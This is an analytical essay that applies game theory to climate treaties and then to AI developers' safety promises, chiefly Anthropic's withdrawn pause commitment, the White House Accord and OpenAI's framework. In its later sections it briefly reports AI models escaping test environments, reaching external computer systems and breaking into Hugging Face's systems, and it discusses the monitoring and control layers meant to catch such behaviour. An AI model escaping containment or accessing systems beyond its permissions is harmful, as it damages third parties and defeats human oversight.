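Scott Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) models the problem as a prisoner's dilemma with any number of identical states. In each round, every state either cuts its emissions or pollutes. Suppose a cut costs the state that makes it 3 and gives every state, including that one, a benefit of 1. If z states cut, each polluter gets z and each state that cuts gets z − 3. A state always gains 2 by polluting, because it saves 3 and loses only the benefit of 1 from its own cut. Yet with 100 states,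 each gets 97 if they all cut and nothing if they all pollute.

### Why the treaty stops at four members

Barrett's treaty punishes cheating much as the sellers did. In the next round, the cheater has to cut emissions alone while all the other members pollute, and then everyone goes back to cutting.

Each punisher gets 1 in that round, from the cheater's cut. If the N members forgive the cheater and all cut, each gets N − 3. So the punishers are willing to punish only if 1 ≥ N − 3, which limits the treaty to four members. With four members, each punisher gets 1 either way. With ten, each would get 1 by punishing and 7 by forgiving, so the members would forgive.

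Barrett's general limit is (b + c)/d, where c is the cost of a cut, b is the value of each cut to a polluter, and d is the value of each cut to a state that cuts. In this example, b and d are both 1 and c is 3, so the limit is again 4.

The limit does not depend on how many states there are. If four of 100 states join, each member gets 1 and each of the 96 outsiders gets 4, for a total of 388, compared with 9,700 if all 100 cut.

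A treaty can include more states when cutting emissions costs more, but it then achieves little. A member gets only 1 while punishing a violator, so members would rather forgive than punish whenever the treaty is worth more than 1 to each of them. If a cut cost 149, a treaty could sustain cooperation among 150 states, but each would gain only 1 from it. Barrett concluded that states can sustain full cooperation on a global problem only when the total gains from it are small.

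He found much the same limit for states that always honour the treaties they sign but are free not to sign. If one member leaves a treaty of five, the other four still get 1 each by cutting emissions, so they carry on and the leaver benefits without making cuts of its own. If one leaves a treaty of four, the other three get nothing by cutting and may as well stop. A larger treaty could include a clause saying that everyone will stop if anyone leaves, but the remaining members would want to ignore it as soon as someone left.

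### Naming the punishers

A treaty can have more members if fewer of them punish. In *Regional versus global cooperation for climate control*, Asheim, Froyn and colleagues (2006) studied a world with two regional treaties in which only members from the cheater's own region punish. Suppose each region has four members, which doubles the number of states taking part to eight. When one cheats, its three neighbours pollute for a round and get 5 each from the cuts made by the cheater and the four states in the other region. Forgiving the cheater would gain them nothing, because each would still get 5 with all eight states cutting.

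Camilla Froyn and Jon Hovi went further in 2008 by having the treaty specify which members punish cheating. *Literature Review of Repeated Game Analyses on International Environmental Agreements* (Fujita and Takashima, 2016) sets out the conditions. Suppose the treaty has N members and designates m of them to pollute for one round after any cheating, while everyone else, including the cheater, cuts emissions.

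A state that cheats gains 2 now. In the next round it loses 1 for each of the m states that punish it, so it complies if mδ ≥ 2, where δ is the discount factor. Refusing to cut emissions during the punishment also gains 2 and loses m a round later, so the same condition deters it. Because δ is below 1, at least three punishers are needed, and three are enough if δ is at least 2/3.

A punisher gets N − m while punishing and would get N − 3 by forgiving. It is willing to punish if N − m ≥ N − 3, which means that m can be at most 3. So the treaty needs exactly three punishers, and N has dropped out of both conditions. Any number of states from four upwards can take part. (With four members, the three punishers are all the other members, so this is Barrett's treaty again.)

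The general conditions in Fujita and Takashima's review give the same result. When a cut is worth the same to every state, m must be at least (c − b)/(δb) and at most c/b, which here means at least 2/δ and at most 3.

The table shows what each state gets in the round after one of 100 members cheats.

| Response | Cheater | Each punisher | Each other member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone forgives | 97 | – | 97 |
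| All 99 others pollute | −2 | 1 | – |
| Three named members pollute | 94 | 97 | 94 |

In these examples a state either cuts fully or not at all. Asheim and Holtsmark (2009), in *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation*, let states choose any level of emissions and found that an efficient treaty can still include every state if the states are patient enough.

### Who has to agree to forgive

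The two results differ because every member, including the cheater, would gain from forgiveness when all 99 others are supposed to punish, but not when only three are. With three punishers, the cheater and the 96 bystanders would each gain 3 from forgiveness, but the punishers would gain nothing. Under weak renegotiation-proofness, the test that Asheim and his co-authors use, states abandon a punishment only if all of them would gain, so the three punishers' indifference is enough to keep it in place.

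This protection is weak, because if a conference of members could forgive a violation by majority vote, 97 of the 100 would have a reason to vote for forgiveness. The other three could still pollute, but they would then be breaking the treaty.

Changing the cost of a cut slightly, to 3.50, breaks the tie. Each punisher then gains 0.50 by punishing, though δ must be at least 5/6 because cheating is also more tempting. But the other 97 states would still gain 3 each from forgiveness, or 291 in total, and could pay the punishers the 1.50 they would lose. The bystanders have a reason to pay even if the cheater contributes nothing, so the cheater could still avoid punishment.

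Barrett had considered partial punishment in an appendix to his 1998 paper and rejected it. He required every innocent member to be content with the punishment, and the bystanders never are. He then found that letting the innocent members compensate each other did not help. Each state that stops cutting saves 3, but each of the N − 1 innocent states loses 1, so as a group they want to punish only if N is at most 4.

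Which assumption fits a real treaty depends on how its members make decisions. Three states with a firm right to punish that they could not trade away could hold together a treaty of any size. But a treaty probably could not stop them from trading that right away, since states can exchange favours on many other issues.

*International environmental agreements with the formation of multiple coalitions* points out that members may compete to be chosen as punishers, because a punisher does better than a bystander. In the example, a punisher gets 97 and a bystander gets 94.

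### Asking less of everyone

Another way to include more states is to ask each to cut less. In a later model by Barrett, which Fujita and Takashima summarise, states agree to make only part of the full cut. If one cheats, it has to make the full cut for a round while the others cut less than usual.

With 100 very patient states and the same costs and benefits as before, such a treaty can be worth up to 33 to each member. Each member makes about 34 per cent of the full cut. If one state cheats, the others drop to about 33 per cent, and the cheater's extra effort makes up for what they lose. The total gain is 3,300, about a third of what full cuts would bring but far more than the 388 from a treaty of four.

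Barrett saw a choice between treaties in which a few states make deep emissions cuts and treaties in which many states make shallow ones. Asheim and Holtsmark reply that a treaty among patient states can be both broad and deep, provided that only some of them punish a violation. Their argument therefore depends on the assumption that the other states cannot call off the punishment.

### Forty students in Oslo

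Helland and Hovi (2004), in *The Theory of Full International Cooperation*, tested two of Barrett's predictions on 40 students at the University of Oslo. One was that more people cooperate when cooperation costs more. The other was that the number who cooperate does not depend on group size.

The students played in groups of five or ten. In each round, a student could keep some money or contribute it, which paid everyone in the group 3 units. After each round, the game had a 90 per cent chance of continuing. Halfway through each day, the experimenters explained Barrett's solution and began drawing lots to decide who was expected to contribute. These are the percentages who did:

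| Group size | Cost of contributing | Predicted | Before explanation | After explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 60 | 42.7 | 54.1 |
| 5 | 12 | 100 | 17.1 | 16.4 |
| 10 | 6 | 30 | 49.5 | 52.4 |
| 10 | 12 | 50 | 33.0 | 29.0 |

Raising the cost reduced cooperation in every case. In groups of ten, the experimenters also tried a cost of 21 before the explanation. The theory predicted that 70 per cent would contribute, but only 22.7 per cent did. Larger groups had more contributors rather than the same number.

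This counts against the model as a forecast of behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about renegotiation. Never contributing is also renegotiation-proof at every cost level, so a group that fails to cooperate doesn't contradict Barrett's limit. The students saw each other's choices on a screen but could not discuss whether to forgive anyone, and Barrett's argument depends on that discussion.

### A penalty that Kyoto's members still had to negotiate

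Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, 37 countries accepted limits on their emissions for 2008 to 2012, on average 5 per cent below their 1990 levels, according to Harstad's (2019) lecture slides, *Environmental Economics 4910*. A country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess in the next period, with a surcharge of 30 per cent (the slides round this to a third). If it emitted 10 million tonnes too much, it would lose 13 million tonnes from its next allowance.

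The members had not yet agreed on the later allowances from which the penalty would be deducted. A country that expected to lose 13 million tonnes could therefore demand an allowance 13 million tonnes larger before accepting a new limit, and the others might well agree in order to keep it in the treaty. The larger allowance would cancel the penalty without a vote to waive it.

The penalty was also slow. Fujita and Takashima note that the accounting rules would reveal a breach no earlier than two or three years after the five-year period ended. In the model with three punishers, a loss in the next round has to be worth at least two-thirds of the same loss today. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a loss falls below two-thirds of its present value once it is delayed by a little more than eight years.

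Canada, whose emissions were far above its Kyoto limit, announced its withdrawal in 2011, before the commitment period was over and years before any penalty could have taken effect. No outside body could enforce the penalty for exceeding the limit, and the treaty had no penalty for leaving. Barrett had pointed out in 1998 that Kyoto had no means of deterring states from staying outside it.

Canada's exit fits his view that compliance is the smaller problem. The most a member can gain by breaking a treaty is roughly what it would gain by leaving, so a threat strong enough to keep it in would also make it comply. Most treaties lack such a threat. Battaglini and Harstad (2016), in *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties*, observe that democracies have signed hundreds of environmental agreements in recent decades and most lack effective enforcement or monitoring. States may keep these agreements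 mainly because they require little.

### Trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, which took effect in 1989, phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. It restricts trade in these substances between members and non-members, and every country has ratified it.

Members can punish an outsider by restricting trade, without damaging the ozone layer. They also have their own reasons to do so. If members banned the chemicals but kept trading freely, production could move to countries outside the treaty and undo the benefit of the ban. Manufacturers that had switched to substitutes would presumably also welcome protection from cheaper imports. Barrett credits the threat of trade sanctions with deterring countries from staying outside and helping to make members comply.

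The payoffs were also unusually favourable. According to Barrett, the benefits of a ban so far exceeded its cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country followed. The main task was persuading poorer countries to join, which took payments as well as threats. The treaty's success therefore shows that trade restrictions can work when most of the big producers already want to comply, but not that they could sustain a treaty that requires expensive cuts.

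Trade restrictions would be harder to use for greenhouse gases, because making and moving almost anything releases some. A broad restriction would raise prices for the countries that impose it, so they might soon want to drop it. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) warned that trade restrictions powerful enough to matter may lack credibility and legitimacy. He recommended separate but linked agreements on individual gases instead of a single treaty.

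### Unequal states, mistakes and new governments

States differ widely, and models that account for this give different results for how large a treaty can be. In *Renegotiations in the Greenhouse*, if states can renegotiate just once, the only renegotiation-proof outcome is a coalition of China and the United States. More frequent renegotiation makes larger coalitions possible, because members can punish those who leave, but a coalition of every state remains unstable. *Self-Enforcing Climate Coalitions for Farsighted Countries* finds that much larger coalitions can survive renegotiation if states consider how others will respond to their joining or leaving.

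States could also form many small groups of similar countries, each punishing members that break its agreement. In the model of multiple coalitions mentioned earlier, groups of two or three are stable when δ is at least 1/2. However, each group cuts emissions only as much as suits its own members. In a world of 100 identical states, a member of a group of three would make only 3 per cent of the cut that would be best for everyone.

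Another difficulty is that the number of punishers must be whole. As the cost of a cut rises from 3 towards 4, the treaty can still use at most three punishers, and the required δ climbs from 2/3 towards 1. At a cost of 4, the treaty can use a fourth punisher, and the required δ falls to 3/4. In *An international agreement with full participation to tackle the stock of greenhouse gases*, Kratzsch, Sieg and Stegemann found a similar jump in a model where gases build up in the atmosphere. They also found that treaties are easier to reach for gases that last longer.

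All these punishments depend on members being able to see who cheated. If emissions data are poor, members may punish a state that did nothing wrong. In the treaty of 100, the world loses 291 when three states punish for one round and 9,603 when all 99 others do. Partial punishment is therefore much safer when mistakes are likely.

Renegotiation can make a treaty work better. States may put off investing in clean technology if they expect others to demand larger cuts from them once they have it. Harstad (2010) found that the possibility of renegotiation can solve this problem completely. If the original limits are very strict, a state that has invested can meet them more easily than other states can, so it gets better terms when they all agree to relax the limits. This requires the strict limits to stay in force if the talks fail, but a state can easily escape its limit by leaving the treaty,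 as Canada did with the Kyoto Protocol.

The models also treat each state as one player with lasting preferences, although governments change. Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*, argue that changes of government can increase the number of states that sign. Politicians want future governments to protect the environment but are tempted to spend more while they are in office. A treaty lets them bind their successors, which is most attractive when politics is unstable and polarised. But a successor who never wanted the treaty may leave it. The United States left the 2015 Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 under a new president, and gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave again.

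## Anthropic's promise to pause and its withdrawal

When a company makes a safety promise on its own and no law backs it, the company's leaders can drop it whenever they agree among themselves, whereas a country that leaves a climate treaty still has to deal with the other members. Anthropic, the American developer of the AI system Claude, promised in 2023 to stop building more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, and that November it announced that it had delayed a new model anyway.

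### The promise of 2023

Anthropic (2023) made the promise in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 19 September. The company sorted models into AI safety levels, based loosely on the American government's rules for handling dangerous germs. It put its own models at level 2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. A model would reach level 3 if it made catastrophic misuse, such as a biological attack, substantially more likely, or if it showed early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help.

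Each level required stronger protection against theft and misuse. If Anthropic could not provide it in time, the company would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Scaling here means making models more capable, through more computing power or better algorithms. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, described this commitment as perhaps the "most notable aspect" of the company's policy and stressed that Anthropic was acting unilaterally.

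Anthropic also rejected in advance the excuse that a rival's model already posed the same catastrophic risk as Claude. In a footnote, the company said it would leave out other developers' language models when judging how much risk its own models added. It worried that counting them would lead to a "race to the bottom".

Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post giving their own views for the research organisation GovAI, that the policy had one narrow exception. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

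### Looser terms in 2024 and 2025

Anthropic kept the central promise when it rewrote the policy in October 2024. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place. But the rewrite widened the exception. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic could lower its own safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic said it would put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

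Other requirements became less specific. Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance and instead required its staff to argue that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold. Early signs that a model could copy itself would lead to more checks, but would no longer automatically trigger stricter safeguards. Anthropic also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter one had led staff to test often rather than well. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days late under the old schedule.

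In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each new safety level before it built models at the level below. Two months later, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that it might have abandoned one of its earliest promises.

A further revision, on 14 May 2025, narrowed the range of thieves that level 3 security had to stop. It excluded all sophisticated insiders, whereas the previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated ones under a state's control. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, so the few employees capable of stealing one added little risk. That may well be right, but the change made the standard easier to meet in the same month that Anthropic first put its level 3 safeguards into effect.

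### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, contained a promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February as version 3.0, omits that promise. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what the company thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

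| | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fall behind | Pause training or deployment, unless rivals are doing less | Delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
| Existing level 3 protections | Required | Still required |
| Security against theft by hostile states | Anthropic's own duty at a higher level | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Safety goals | Requirements for each level | A public roadmap of goals that are not "hard commitments" |
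| Assessment of risk | Reports on whether models and safeguards meet the standard | A report on overall risk every three to six months |

Williams and Freund point out that under its old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors did not match them. It now begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

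Anthropic also raised the threshold at which automated AI research would call for stricter measures. The old threshold was a model that could do all the work of a remote junior researcher at the company. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new threshold was a model that could fit two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic had concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the old threshold, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway.

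### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

Anthropic (2026) said in the statement accompanying the new version that the old policy had partly worked. To meet the level 3 requirements, the company had built better systems for blocking requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months, and governments had begun to require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks.

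The thresholds, however, had turned out far more ambiguous than Anthropic expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing did not prove the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous too. By the time such a study ended, more powerful models were already available.

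This ambiguity weakened a hope behind the original promise, that clear evidence of danger would persuade other companies and governments to act. Governments had moved slowly, and American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also doubted that it could by itself meet the requirements for more powerful models. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND described the strictest security standard, meant to stop the most capable states, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

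Anthropic's broadest argument was that a unilateral pause could make the world less safe. If a responsible developer stopped and others carried on, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the responsible one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The strength of this argument depends on how likely a careless rival is to take the lead. Suppose a careful developer is closest to building a very powerful model, and the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent if it carries on, 1 per cent if it pauses to improve its safeguards and still builds the model first, and 20 per cent if a careless rival overtakes it during the pause. The pause then lowers the overall risk only if the rival's chance of overtaking is below about 21 per cent.

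A pause might also change how the rival behaves. If it led the government to impose rules that cut the risk from the rival's model to 5 per cent, pausing could not make things worse, even if the rival was certain to overtake. Ambiguous tests do the most damage here, because a company that stops without clear evidence of danger is less likely to persuade anyone else. The argument for carrying on is also open to abuse, because two developers who each believe they are the careful one will both carry on.

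### Three situations that depend on competitors

Appendix A of the new policy keeps a duty to delay in two situations where the case against pausing is weak and adds a milder duty in a third. A "highly capable" model here is one that crosses the new threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | Trigger | What Anthropic promises | When the duty ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk | When Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead |
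| Competitors with strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own safeguards reduce risk at least as much as theirs | When Anthropic catches up with them |
| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay | No stated end |

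Anthropic judges for itself whether any of these applies. It warns that it will often lack the information to be sure and will have to use its best judgement. No outside body decides who is in the lead or whether a competitor's safety argument is good enough.

The duty to wait while in the lead can last only as long as the lead, so Anthropic may lose its advantage but should never fall far behind. The duty may not last long. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

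Another weakness of the duty to keep up with careful competitors is that it applies only if all the relevant competitors have strong safeguards, so it stops applying if even one does not. By contrast, when a debt is owed to many bondholders, one holder who refuses a new deal can keep the old obligation in force.

Appendix A requires no delay when Anthropic is level with a careless rival, which is probably when the pressure to cut corners is strongest. If Anthropic goes ahead with risky models partly because others would impose similar risks anyway, it must explain this in its risk report, along with how its safeguards compare with those of its competitors, the benefits of continuing and what it has done to encourage regulation.

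Anthropic has also changed its definition of a highly capable model. It amended the policy four more times by July 2026 and revised this threshold twice. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from 8 July, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A model also crosses it if the overall pace of AI progress doubles, probably because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. The threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other sources of progress slow down enough to keep the overall pace the same. Anthropic explained that it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and had found this difficult to define. The explanation is plausible, but the company can still adjust the trigger as well as judge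 whether anyone has reached it.

Since April, the policy has also stated that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer, but it does not require a pause in those cases.

### Who can release Anthropic

Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, propose any changes. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees that helps choose Anthropic's directors. Version 3.4 kept this rule. Anthropic must publish each new version, with a list of the differences, by the day it takes effect, but the public cannot stop a change.

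The trust has more power over some other decisions. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on comparisons with competitors' risks, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a report, and Anthropic's choice of reviewers needs the trust's approval. But all these powers come from the policy. The board could remove them without the trust's consent, after consulting it, much as Cardozo thought the parties to a contract could change a clause forbidding changes.

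Other checks cover whether Anthropic follows its policy, not whether the policy is strong enough. Employees can report suspected breaches anonymously, and about once a year an outside firm reviews whether the company has followed its main procedures. Neither check helps once the board has removed a requirement. The law also does little to hold Anthropic to the policy, which the company describes as voluntary. Anthropic covers its legal duties, such as those under California's SB 53, in a separate document.

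### What critics said

The physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns for AI regulation, blamed AI companies for the race that Anthropic gave as its reason for withdrawing the promise. According to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, he told Axios that the companies had stalled meaningful regulation for years. He argued that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. This is a fair criticism of the industry, but it is less clear how far it applies to Anthropic, which says it has long supported regulation.

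Williams and Freund also thought that Anthropic should press harder for regulation, since by its own reasoning only collective action can solve the problem. They accepted that the problem was real, but their first reaction to the new version was rather negative. The promise had meant that releasing a model without adequate safeguards would do more harm to Anthropic's reputation. A real pause would have shown that the company took the danger seriously and might have pushed others to act. They did not expect a report admitting to high risk to have the same effect if Anthropic released the model anyway.

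They also worried that some of the eleven other companies that had adopted similar policies might now weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. Anthropic could have made other promises that did not depend on its rivals, such as setting a minimum budget for its safety goals or requiring its board to approve the release of very capable models. It set its own goals and judged its own progress.

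On reflection, Williams and Freund became more positive. They thought it better to admit that a promise was unrealistic than to leave it in the policy when the company would not follow it. The old policy had also encouraged poor judgement. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed a threshold, it might have to pause, so it had a reason to conclude that the model had not. (American thrifts had a similar reason to count goodwill as capital.) With the pause gone, the company can admit to a risk without having to stop work. Williams and Freund also valued the new reports for covering powerful models that Anthropic uses internally as well as those it sells.

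Some outsiders were less troubled than others when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, partly because they had already doubted that the company would keep it. The theory predicts that outsiders will doubt a promise that its maker can cancel.

### A reversal, and partly a lesson

Anthropic withdrew its promise unilaterally. The public, whom the promise was meant to protect, never agreed to give it up, and competitors did not have to agree. The result still resembled the games in which both players forgive, because everyone with the power to enforce the promise belonged to Anthropic.

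Some of the reasons were based on new information. Anthropic could not have known in 2023 how its laboratory trial would turn out or how inconclusive its tests would be. This is a good reason to replace precise thresholds with broader judgements about risk.

The difficulty of setting a precise threshold is a weaker reason to drop the duty to pause, because Anthropic could still have promised to stop whenever it judged the risk unacceptable. The main argument against such a promise is competition. Anthropic had foreseen this in 2023, when it refused to use its rivals' models as an excuse, and from October 2024 it also had an exception for competitors with weaker safeguards. It removed the general duty before the situation it feared had arisen, so it was not simply using the exception.

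One argument for withdrawing a promise early is that a company that waits until the promise is about to stop a valuable product has a strong motive to find excuses. Anthropic also changed course publicly and explained its reasons. But it had just reported that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached a threshold, so the old policy may have been about to stop such a product.

The promise seems to have worked while Anthropic could keep it without giving up its position in the race. By Anthropic's own account, the promise led it to build safeguards it could put in place alone at reasonable cost. At that stage, the company therefore had little reason to seek release from the promise.

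### Slowing down without a promise

Anthropic's leaders still had some interest in slowing down. In June 2026, according to The Next Web, the company called for a coordinated slowdown but stopped short of pausing on its own. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that safety work needed time to catch up.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. The delay of at least six weeks was meant to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. He said that no safety incident had prompted it. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on capabilities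 to projects such as alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Anthropic also adopted, "as an experiment", a 14-day waiting period between training a model that advances the frontier and using that model in research to make future models more capable.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, gave a median estimate that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though they thought that slightly too low. The delay holds up one training run while other research continues. Both assessments could be right, since a delay can remove much of a company's lead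 while barely postponing dangerous AI.

The waiting period could matter more because it applies to every new frontier model. The same forecasters estimated that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. They thought the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed for a future law would do more, but still not enough. All these estimates are medians from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty.

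The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14 days almost absurdly inadequate. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September proposal to slowing to 50 km/h. After the November announcement, he thought 85 was closer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected to Anthropic's strategy of leading the race to set a good example. He argued that if even the best company's safety practices are inadequate, drawing others into the race does more harm than the example does good.

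In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), rejected a general pause but wrote that if the company came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". This is close to the promise that Anthropic had withdrawn, but it appears in an essay and depends entirely on what the company believes. Anthropic had gone public 11 days earlier, raising $81 billion in what Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, describes as the largest initial public offering on record. Some of the new shareholders may not welcome long delays.

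Outsiders also can't easily tell how much the delay changed. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next few weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that if the company were using the announcement as cover, an employee would probably expose it. By then, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. They may be able to see whether the company waits the full 14 days, but Anthropic can end the experiment without their consent.

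## Agreements among rival AI developers to slow down

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause mainly because a less careful rival might overtake it. If all the leading developers agreed to slow down together, none would have to fear this. But they could later agree to speed up again, and nobody else would have a say in that decision unless the original agreement provided for it.

No joint slowdown exists yet. The nearest thing is a statement on safety controls that six companies signed in September 2026.

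### The White House Accord

President Donald Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Three of them had recently disclosed that their models had reached external computer systems during tests.

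The accord calls for four layers of control at any company that trains and deploys frontier models, the most advanced ones. The company should monitor what its models can do and how they behave, including whether they hack into systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. An independent board committee should receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company acts on them.

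The accord does not limit how fast a company may develop AI. It creates no new legal requirements and sets no penalty for ignoring it. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

A signatory can therefore relax its own controls without asking anyone outside the company. Its auditor may object, but the objection goes to a committee of the company's own board. The six signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so they would already have a place to agree on easier standards if they all wanted them.

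According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. The signatories and the White House disagree about how much remains to be done. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. If legislators share Sacks's view, they may rely on a promise that the companies can drop instead of passing a binding law.

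### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. But *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements".

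OpenAI attached conditions to this. It would first confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that adjusting did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. A group of internal safety leaders advises on whether safeguards are adequate, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

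Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. Its weak point is the condition about overall risk. Once a rival has released a dangerous system, a second one may add little to the total risk, so OpenAI could honestly conclude that weaker safeguards made no meaningful difference. Every other developer could reason the same way, which is why Anthropic's 2023 policy ruled out counting rivals' models. Staying a little safer than the rival would limit the damage, but the safeguards of everyone who copied the clause would still depend on the least careful developer.

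The clause is at least credible as a threat, because OpenAI would save time and money by carrying it out. In this it resembles the compensating punishment between two sellers, except that the public bears the harm.

The wording may soon change. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In the breach, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the framework, linking to the April 2025 page, when it classed Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing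 major training runs. The company was still working on a framework to codify this.

### A pause that the punishers would rather restore

In this hypothetical example with invented payoffs, three developers agree to stop building more capable models, and each gets 6 a year while they all comply. A developer that races ahead gains 4, but it also makes a serious accident more likely, which lowers each developer's payoff by 3, including its own.

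| Number racing | Each developer that races | Each developer that pauses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | – |

Each developer gets 1 more a year by racing than by pausing, whatever the others do, but if they all race, each gets only 1 a year, compared with 6 if they all pause. They could threaten to resume the race permanently if anyone cheats, but after someone cheated, they would all do better by restoring the pause than by carrying out the threat.

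A shorter punishment has the same flaw. Suppose the cheat must pause for a year while the other two race to catch up. The cheat gets nothing, but each punisher gets 4 instead of the 6 it would get by forgiving. If the others are sure to forgive, a developer can cheat, collect 7 and go back to 6 the next year. All three can foresee this, so none has much reason to pause.

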